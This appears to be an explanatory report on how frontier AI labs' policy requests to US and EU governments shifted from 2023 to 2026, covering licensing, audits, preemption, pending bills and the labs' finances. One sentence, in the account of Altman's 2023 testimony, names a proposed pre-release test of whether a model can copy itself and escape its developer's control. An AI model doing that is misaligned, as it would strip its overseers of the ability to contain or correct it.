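# How frontier AI labs changed their policy positions, 2023–2026

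## What counts as a lab's policy position?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Since 2023 they have told governments which rules they want, in hearings, filings, letters and essays, and several have changed what they ask for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the clearest example. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models. In March 2025 the company asked the White House for federal preemption, meaning a national law or rule that displaces state laws on the same matter.

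OpenAI's two requests may be compatible. A company could want one federal agency to license its models and also want fifty state legislatures not to regulate them. Whether OpenAI changed its position depends on what each request would have done in practice, and on how much weight a spoken answer to a senator should get relative to a written filing.

Six companies make up most of the American record:

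- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Anthropic makes Claude; former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, among them its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- Google makes the Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind.
- Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud business and trains some models of its own.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built the Llama models, which outsiders can download and run themselves.
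- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok.

Microsoft is the borderline case among the six labs. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the other five, but not Microsoft, as firms that a draft federal safety bill would cover. However, Microsoft lobbies on the same bills and has a large financial interest in how they treat OpenAI.

### The forms a position takes

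A lab's stated position is what it says publicly, in its own name, that governments should do. Some documents tie a company to its request more firmly than others. A reasonable ranking puts sworn testimony first and an executive's private giving last, though the order in between is debatable.

Testimony to Congress ranks highest because the witness speaks for the company, on a permanent record, to people who can ask follow-up questions. The questioning matters more than the oath. Lying to Congress about a fact is a crime, but no prosecutor will charge a witness for an insincere opinion such as "we need a licensing agency." A senator can, however, ask which models the agency would cover and who would run it. The main limitation is that witnesses usually answer broad questions rather than questions about a specific bill.

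A formal filing is a written submission to a government body that has asked for comment, such as OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House. Lawyers and policy staff review the wording and the company signs the result, so filings are the best documents for comparing one year with another. However, a company risks nothing by asking for policies it will never get, and it is hard to tell why a filing leaves something out.

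A letter on a named bill deals with text that might become law. The California legislature has a formal category, "support if amended", for support that depends on named changes, and a letter in that category shows clause by clause what a company would accept. Letters on bills could rank first as evidence for these reasons, but they do not generalise well. A company's opposition to one bill over its liability clause reveals little about its position on the next bill.

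The chief executive's essay ranks below these. Readers take it for the company's view, usually rightly, and it often gives reasoning that a filing leaves out. But nobody cross-examines the author, and the company's lobbyists may later ask for something weaker. Where an essay and a bill letter differ, the letter is the better guide to how the company will act in a legislature.

The trade association's letter is disputed evidence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose membership has included Google and Meta, campaigns for a single national AI standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the group asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad state AI law, which he signed anyway, and its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through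 2035. (The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.)

Critics of the industry think such a letter reveals what Google wants, because members pay for the association and can have it make requests they would rather not sign themselves. Companies reply that an association's position is a compromise among its members, many of which train no frontier models, and that nobody quits over one letter. Both accounts can be true, and the letter rarely contains the evidence to choose between them. Large companies also tend to belong to several associations, which do not always act alike. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the draft federal bill that Hendrix described, while CCIA was not among the nine organisations that a sponsor's office quoted praising the bill's successor.

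An executive's personal donation is weaker still as evidence of a company's position. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given his own money to a super PAC, a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. One can argue that his wealth comes largely from OpenAI, that he knows its interests as well as anyone, and that politicians will not distinguish between him and the company. But a donor may be motivated by taxes or foreign policy, and a colleague may be funding the opposing candidate. The bigger problem is that a donation doesn't state a policy request, so readers can only infer one from the recipient's platform.

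A lab's stated position is one it gives in its own name, so an association's letter or a private gift does not count as one. Letters and gifts can still be evidence of what a company wants, and should count for more when they match what the company itself has signed.

### Licensing, transparency, evaluation and preemption

Suppose a state legislature worries that a chatbot could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus, and wants developers to test every frontier model for that ability. Legislators could write this rule in several ways, and a lab might support one version but oppose another.

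Written as a transparency law, the rule requires each developer to publish its plan for testing and managing the virus danger, and to report serious incidents. The state can fine a company that publishes nothing, but it cannot block a model that fails the test. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) divides the usual duties into safety frameworks (how the company assesses catastrophic risk across its models), model cards (what it found when it tested a particular model) and reports of "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Bullock argues that a company can comply while disclosing very little, as when xAI met California's law with a framework he calls barebones.

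If the rule requires independent evaluation, a body outside the lab either runs the virus test or audits the lab's own testing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that, of the three states with frontier safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires third-party audits. Because the developer hires and pays the auditor under the Illinois law, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He proposes a federal agency that licenses auditors and can revoke their licences. Licensing would not be enough if developers could ignore a bad audit, and he found it unclear whether the June 2026 federal draft would force them to act on one. A model could therefore go on sale even if an auditor concluded that its virus safeguards were inadequate.

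A licensing version of the rule would forbid release until an agency had reviewed the virus results and approved it, so the model would stay off the market if the government didn't respond. As of early December 2026, no US statute requires this for frontier models. The closest proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in November. Under their bill, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on carrying out its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

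A government can also have the power to stop a model without requiring permission in advance. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal safety bill, would create this kind of power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a version in which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under licensing the company has to show that its model should be approved.

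The distinction began to matter in practice on 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration used export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime, though strictly it was a recall, since Fable 5 was already on the market. He is right that the government improvised it from powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

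Preemption determines whether the state can have its own virus rule. Suppose the state chose the evaluation version and requires an outside test every three months, and Congress then passes a law requiring one audit a year. If the federal law is a ceiling, the quarterly test is void and labs need only one audit a year everywhere. If the federal law is a floor, the quarterly test stands because it is stricter, and the federal law overrides only weaker laws, such as a neighbouring state's requirement for an audit every two years. A moratorium, which the Senate rejected in 2025, would be harsher because it would void the virus rule without putting a federal rule in its place.

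In June 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Accounts differed on what that covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the existing state safety laws, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office listed those laws among the ones the draft would federalise. Bullock thought a court would probably read the phrase more broadly than that. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

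The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, narrowed the clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. That would block the quarterly virus test, but not a state rule telling hospitals how to use a model, protections for minors or laws that apply to everyone. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing statutes. A state licensing rule does not fit squarely within any of the three areas, though a court might still strike it down for conflicting with the federal scheme.

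In November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor. That leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The invented state tests four times a year, but only for viruses. The federal audit is annual but also covers cyberattacks and loss of control. Either could be called stricter. A lab that says it favours "a federal standard" has therefore not yet taken much of a position, because the phrase could mean a ceiling, a floor or, at a stretch, a moratorium.

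### The laws, bills and orders

Most of the labs' letters and filings respond to something a government had just done or was about to do. After the Senate struck the moratorium, President Trump pursued the same end through an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold part of their federal broadband money. In March 2026 he asked Congress for what the White House called a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bullock dates the administration's new interest in testing models, and Trahan's willingness to co-author a bill, to Anthropic's announcement that spring of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The September accord also came from the White House. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft is the only one of the six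 labs that did not sign.

| Date | Event | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Safety plans, a shutdown capability and outside audits for the largest models |
| July 2025 | Senate strikes the ten-year state-law moratorium, 99 to 1 | No enforcement of state AI laws, and no federal rules instead |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Transparency law: published safety frameworks and incident reports |
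| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against state AI laws; loss of some broadband funds for states with "onerous" ones |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | Transparency law with some rulemaking power; takes effect January 2027 |
| March 2026 | White House publishes a legislative framework | A request that Congress set one light national standard |
| May 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | Transparency law plus third-party audits |
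| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on advanced AI security | Voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days; no licensing |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act draft | Audits every six months; three-year bar on state laws about model development |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published frameworks, yearly audits, emergency orders; a ceiling in three areas |
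| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary internal controls and an outside auditor; not enforceable |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes floor preemption for the FRONTIER Act | Stricter state laws survive |

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but its heavier duties also depend on revenue and AI spending. The yearly audit applies only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Continuous assessment by a federally licensed verifier starts at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending.

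By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that Trahan may advance her rewritten version without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. By the end of November, Trahan had published a summary of the rewrite but not the full text.

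*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a Washington panel held on 1 December. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. The other two panelists, a Republican state legislator from Utah and the head of a privacy group, doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapse, so Trahan would then have to reintroduce hers. Her own party would control the House, but the bill would still need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to get rid of the state laws it would now protect.

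## What did the labs ask governments for in 2023?

Most accounts of how OpenAI changed its position start with a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent industry critic. The senators were unusually friendly. Sen. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

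### OpenAI's licensing agency

Altman was most specific when Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three reforms. He proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. The government would set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts outside both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards. In his opening statement, Altman had suggested licensing development as well as release, so a company might have needed permission before training a large model.

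Sen. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used in training, although it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is harder to define. When pressed for examples, he named a model that can persuade or manipulate people and one that could help create novel biological agents. Startups, academic researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face different, lighter rules.

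Altman's persuasion example is hard to square with what he had told Sen. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, a few minutes earlier. He told her that licensing was not for what models could do at the time but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), which might take a long time. Yet he had also told the subcommittee that the ability of models to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with a presidential election due the following year. A regulator who took the persuasion test literally might have wanted to license GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that spring, while one who followed the answer to Hirono might have licensed nothing for years.

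Altman's prepared text was softer than his spoken answers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold, and registration could mean little more than telling an agency that a model exists.

Altman did not endorse some stronger ideas. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked about an open letter from Musk and thousands of others that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length. Hawley also asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue AI companies. Altman replied that he thought they already could and that clearer laws would be welcome, but he proposed no liability rule.

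OpenAI did not ask for federal preemption at the hearing. Marcus was the witness who worried about Missouri and California having different rules, which he thought might force companies to retrain expensive models for each jurisdiction. In reply to Sen. Peter Welch of Vermont, Altman warned instead that regulation could let China overtake American industry and could impose burdens on small companies that only large ones can carry.

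Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. It dealt with systems far beyond AGI and proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. *Governance of superintelligence* also raised the possibility of an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, which went further than anything Altman had told the senators.

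OpenAI also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It said the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. Quartz pointed out that the post left unclear which models would fall below the threshold. If the threshold sat just above GPT-4, OpenAI was asking for a licence on its next major model. If it sat at superintelligence, which OpenAI thought conceivable within ten years, the company might not need a licence until 2033.

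### The other five labs

Microsoft's position was the closest to OpenAI's. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on 25 May 2023, it backed a new federal agency and licences for highly capable models. It also proposed licensing the data centres that run those models and requiring cloud providers to know who their customers are. It wanted to leave ordinary applications, such as a bank's chatbot or a hospital's scheduling tool, to existing laws and regulators, without licences. The data-centre licence would have regulated Microsoft's own cloud business, but it would have been a larger obstacle for small cloud providers.

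Google disagreed publicly and explicitly opposed a "Department of AI". In June it answered a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Google proposed a "hub and spoke" system in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, would issue guidance and existing regulators would apply it in their own sectors, such as banking or medicine. It did not endorse a body with power over the models themselves. Montgomery had taken a similar position at the May hearing, where she argued for regulating particular uses of AI and resisted Sen. Lindsey Graham's attempts to make her endorse a new agency.

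In its response to the same NTIA request, Anthropic asked the government to require outside red-teaming (expert attempts to make a model do harm) before release, make developers register large training runs, and give NIST more money to develop tests. Amodei went further in his testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, saying that new models should have to pass safety tests by third parties and government national-security experts before the public could use them. He called this a testing and auditing regime rather than a licence, but a compulsory test that a model must pass before release is equivalent to a licence.

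Amodei also gave dates, which Altman had avoided. He divided the dangers into near, medium and long term, and thought that in the medium term, within two to three years, models might help many more people carry out biological attacks. On that estimate, Congress would have needed the tests in place by about 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on AI and national security, later borrowed his division. Amodei also asked for a more secure supply chain for advanced chips, and Anthropic's later position on export controls began with that request.

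Meta's main concern was to protect open release. In June, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the first Llama had leaked online. On 18 July Meta published Llama 2, which almost any business could use for free. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that openness made AI safer because outsiders could find and fix flaws. Meta did not endorse licensing. Its business made this predictable, because the power to revoke a licence is only useful if the developer can withdraw the model, and Meta could not recall files that thousands of people had already copied.

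xAI barely has a 2023 position. Musk announced the company on 12 July, months after he had signed the pause letter. In September, after a closed Senate meeting with other technology executives, he told reporters that AI needed a "referee". Both were the personal statements of a man who owned several companies, and one predates the lab. They suggest sympathy for regulation, but they don't say what xAI would have accepted.

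### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models, both internally and with outside testers, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on each model's abilities and limits. They also agreed to share safety information with one another and with governments, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.

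The promises let each company choose its own tests and outside experts. They did not require a company to hold a model back because of any test result, and no agency had the job of checking compliance. The testing promise also covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A consumer regulator might have treated a broken promise as deceptive advertising, but that would have been an indirect way to enforce a safety standard.

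The companies said the commitments would remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That wording let firms with incompatible policy positions sign one document. Microsoft could treat the promises as a step towards licensing, while Google and Meta, which had not asked for licensing, could sign without changing their position. A lab's signature is therefore decent evidence that it was willing to test its models, but not that it wanted a law requiring the tests.

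### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

European lawmakers had a detailed bill, the EU AI Act, while American lawmakers were asking for ideas. The bill put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and through 2022 negotiators argued over whether that category should include general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to almost any task.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation published in June, reported that OpenAI had pressed for a narrower high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. It drew on documents that Perrigo obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests, mainly a white paper that OpenAI sent to the Commission and the Council, the body of member governments, in September 2022. OpenAI argued there that GPT-3, the model family behind ChatGPT, was not in itself high-risk, although customers could put it to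 high-risk uses. High-risk status would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI added that its practices already reflected many of the Act's requirements. It said it banned harmful uses, monitored the applications that customers built, and released products with tight restrictions that it loosened slowly.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* reported that Altman had just spent a month touring world capitals to call for global regulation. On 14 June the European Parliament had approved a text without the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as high-risk, but with a separate, shorter list of duties for developers of what it called foundation models. According to the International Business Times, Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights reviewed the white paper for TIME and concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for".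 She thought the paper showed a technology company using talk of public benefit to cover a financial interest.

In a reply partly reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said EU policymakers had asked for the document. The company said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft as it then stood. This is a fair point about the circumstances, but OpenAI didn't dispute the document's content in the reply.

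The effect of OpenAI's lobbying is harder to judge than Chander suggested. Microsoft, Google and the US government had lobbied for the same result. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) reported that the US government warned EU negotiators that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome" and in some cases impossible. OpenAI's white paper, written before it released ChatGPT, probably did not decide the matter. The companies also won only part of what they wanted, since the Act the EU adopted in 2024 does put duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most capable.

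On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman made the dispute public by telling reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but might stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave. Abiri cites Reuters' report of the London remark as an example of companies using the AI race to argue against oversight, but Altman was talking about whether OpenAI could comply and said nothing about falling behind China. His remark is better evidence of how quickly he would threaten to withdraw a product when a specific law was close to applying to it.

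OpenAI can defend the two positions as consistent. In Washington it asked for strict rules on future models above a high threshold, and in Brussels it opposed strict rules on GPT-3, which was below any threshold Altman had in mind. But the rules it opposed would also have applied to it sooner than the ones it supported.

### Sincere request or protection for incumbents?

Altman feared AI before he had a commercial interest in it. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, a line Blumenthal read out at the hearing. Marcus, who had reason to be suspicious and was sitting next to Altman, told the subcommittee that Altman's sincerity was obvious. Altman told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google rather than on startups. Sen. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large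 companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described Altman's appearance as a charm offensive for light rules that would let companies advance quickly. Marcus warned that day about regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the firms it oversees, and said that a heavy enough burden could "keep out the little players". Hawley thought federal agencies had been captured in this way for a century.

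Exempting startups answers only part of this criticism. Under Altman's scheme, a new company would need no licence until around the time it could compete with OpenAI. The proposed limit on yearly capability growth could be seen as both reducing danger and preserving the ranking of the leading companies. Altman expected only a few companies to be able to train frontier models.

However, if OpenAI only wanted to keep rivals out, a revocable licence was a risky way to do it. Graham pointed out to Altman that an agency able to revoke licences could put OpenAI, the market leader, out of business, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. A registration fee or a paperwork requirement would have burdened small rivals with far less danger to OpenAI. The cynical explanation is more plausible if Altman expected Congress not to act, because the request would then have earned goodwill without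 putting OpenAI at risk.

The labs' support for licensing was not tested in 2023. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework in September that included a licensing body, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised it at a hearing that month. The framework never reached a vote, so no lab had to take a position on its clauses. At the May hearing, Blumenthal had said that many industries favour rules in general but dislike every actual rule, though he sensed something more genuine in this case. The EU record, which he did not yet have, fits the pattern he described, but it concerns a different kind of rule from the one Altman proposed.

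### Which document is the starting point?

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency and independent audits. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* contrasted these requests with OpenAI's March 2025 requests for federal preemption and voluntary testing. Fortune (2025) made the same comparison when Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, calling his new testimony "worlds away" from the old.

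How far OpenAI's position moved depends on which early statement one starts from. In the answer to Kennedy, OpenAI wanted an agency that could block a model, and it later wanted no such agency. The change is smaller if one starts from the written testimony, which mentioned registration as an alternative, so OpenAI had never fully committed itself to licensing. Starting from the superintelligence post, OpenAI could argue that it had not reversed its position on licensing at all, because its 2025 models were still far below superintelligence and voluntary steps were supposed to come first. Someone who starts with the September 2022 white paper would conclude that OpenAI has always resisted rules on the products it is currently selling, and that the spring of 2023 was an exception.

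OpenAI's June 2023 comment to the NTIA gets less attention, but it is the closest match to the 2025 request, which was also a formal filing. Google and Anthropic sent comments too. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and suggested that developers might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. That threshold is much lower than superintelligence, and OpenAI had released models well beyond GPT-4 by March 2025. On this comparison, OpenAI did reverse its position on licensing.

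The other labs started from different positions. Google and Meta did not endorse licensing in 2023, so opposing it later would not be a change. Microsoft endorsed it in a detailed document of its own, so it has less room than OpenAI to dispute what it meant. Anthropic's Amodei called for compulsory tests before release, so asking later for only publication and reporting would be a retreat.

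## How did the labs' money and political spending change?

When Altman proposed a licensing agency in May 2023, the labs had little revenue for a regulator to put at risk. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $2 billion at the end of that year. (Annualised revenue projects recent sales over twelve months, so it is well above actual revenue in a fast-growing company.) Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In 2026 both companies had annualised revenue of tens of billions of dollars.

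### Revenue, valuations and listings

| Date | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $2 billion (company) | – |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion (company) | about $1 billion (company) |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (company) | – |
| May 2026 | – | $47 billion (company) |
| July 2026 | – | over $65 billion (unnamed sources) |
| September 2026 | close to $50 billion (company's finance chief) | – |
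| November 2026 | $50 billion (unnamed sources) | – |

On 29 September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing people familiar with its finances. Nine days later Mills lowered the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. A Reuters source, in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), attributed the overestimate to an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI leaves out sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, while Anthropic counts them and then pays the partners about 16% of each dollar. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gave a simpler explanation, that investors had added 70% growth to a $40 billion figure for August.

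Quarterly revenue is a safer comparison, although the two companies still count it differently. Anthropic's filings show $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and roughly $17 billion for the third. OpenAI had $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, but the third-quarter figure comes from one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

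Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 was an accounting effect. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, traced about $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes and similar instruments, which are debts that can turn into shares and whose accounting value rises with the company's. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes that effect, was $693 million. OpenAI's operating loss was far larger, about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

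OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing power by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases for computing power in an amended filing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but only about half falls due by 2030, so OpenAI has more to pay this decade.

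Anthropic is now a listed company. It confidentially filed a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, announced the filing that day, and made the document public on 26 October. On 19 November it sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The previous IPO record was $75 billion, set by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which owns xAI. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, up from $965 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The shares closed up 17% on the first day, later fell below $83, and were 45% above the offer price on 3 December.

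OpenAI filed confidentially in June too, but has put off its listing until the first half of 2027. Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. Fundraising trouble may also have contributed to the delay. OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors' reluctance pushed it down to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, still well above its $852 billion valuation earlier in the year.

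The remaining labs belong to companies that were rich before 2023, so AI rules threaten a smaller share of their income. They still care about investors. Meta, for example, is trying to raise up to $95 billion in new equity, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" over safety and would not bend to business or political pressure. Its share structure partly supports this promise. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. But the founders' votes do not protect Anthropic from pressure by suppliers and lenders. It warned investors that missing certain payments could also put it in default on other agreements.

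### How a rule costs a lab money

A required delay before release is probably the most expensive kind of rule. If a new model would add $10 billion to a lab's annualised revenue, a 60-day review, the longest the American AI Security Act would allow, would postpone about $1.6 billion of sales. The lab would keep its existing revenue in the meantime, because customers could go on using the older models.

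OpenAI's autumn results suggest that a single release can strongly affect a lab's sales. Its sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September, then stalled for two months. People familiar with the matter blamed the stall largely on a weak reception for GPT-6's successor, GPT-6.2.

A lab must keep paying for computing while it waits. Anthropic earned 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from customers who pay by usage and can leave at any time. Many of its infrastructure contracts run for years and charge for capacity whether or not Anthropic uses it. Franzen found one equipment lease worth about $125 billion over five years, or roughly $69 million a day. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlighted the company's own warning that, because of this mismatch, slower growth could leave it short of cash.

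The loss also depends on whether other labs have to wait. A lab that waits alone can lose customers to rivals, but if a law makes every lab spend 60 days in review, customers who want the newest model have nowhere better to go. A lab could therefore oppose a voluntary pause for itself and support a compulsory one for the whole industry without contradicting itself.

Duplicated compliance costs less than the labs' complaints about fifty state rulebooks might suggest. If an audit cost $5 million, an invented but not unreasonable price, and all fifty states required their own, the total would be $250 million, under 1% of what Anthropic earned in nine months. The expense grows when the rules conflict, because a lab may then need a separate version of a model for one state. It also grows when each state's test has to finish before release, because the tests then delay the model.

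A lab can estimate the price of an audit, but its liability for a disaster has no obvious upper limit. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the average cost would be only $100 million a year. Paying for the damage if it happened would still use up most of the roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. Ordinary companies insure against that kind of loss, but Anthropic told investors that a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover.

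Outside testing can add to the exposure, because some of Anthropic's agreements with model evaluators leave it with uncapped liability for certain third-party claims. A law that required such testing might lead to more of these agreements, unless it also limited what evaluators could demand.

Labs lose sales abroad when controls apply to the models themselves. The main example is the June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model altogether, so it lost sales at home too. The company listed the possible return of such controls among its risks, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). By contrast, the immediate loss from limits on chip sales falls on the chipmaker.

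### How a rule can help a lab

The same hypothetical $5 million audit shows how regulation can protect a large company. The FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits starting at $50 million of revenue. The audit would cost a company of that size 10% of its revenue, but it would cost Anthropic, which had about $35 billion in revenue over the past year, only around 0.01%. The bill's spending condition weakens this point considerably, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

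Review delays might favour established labs more than paperwork does, because those labs can sell older models during a review, while a newcomer waiting to release its first model has no revenue.

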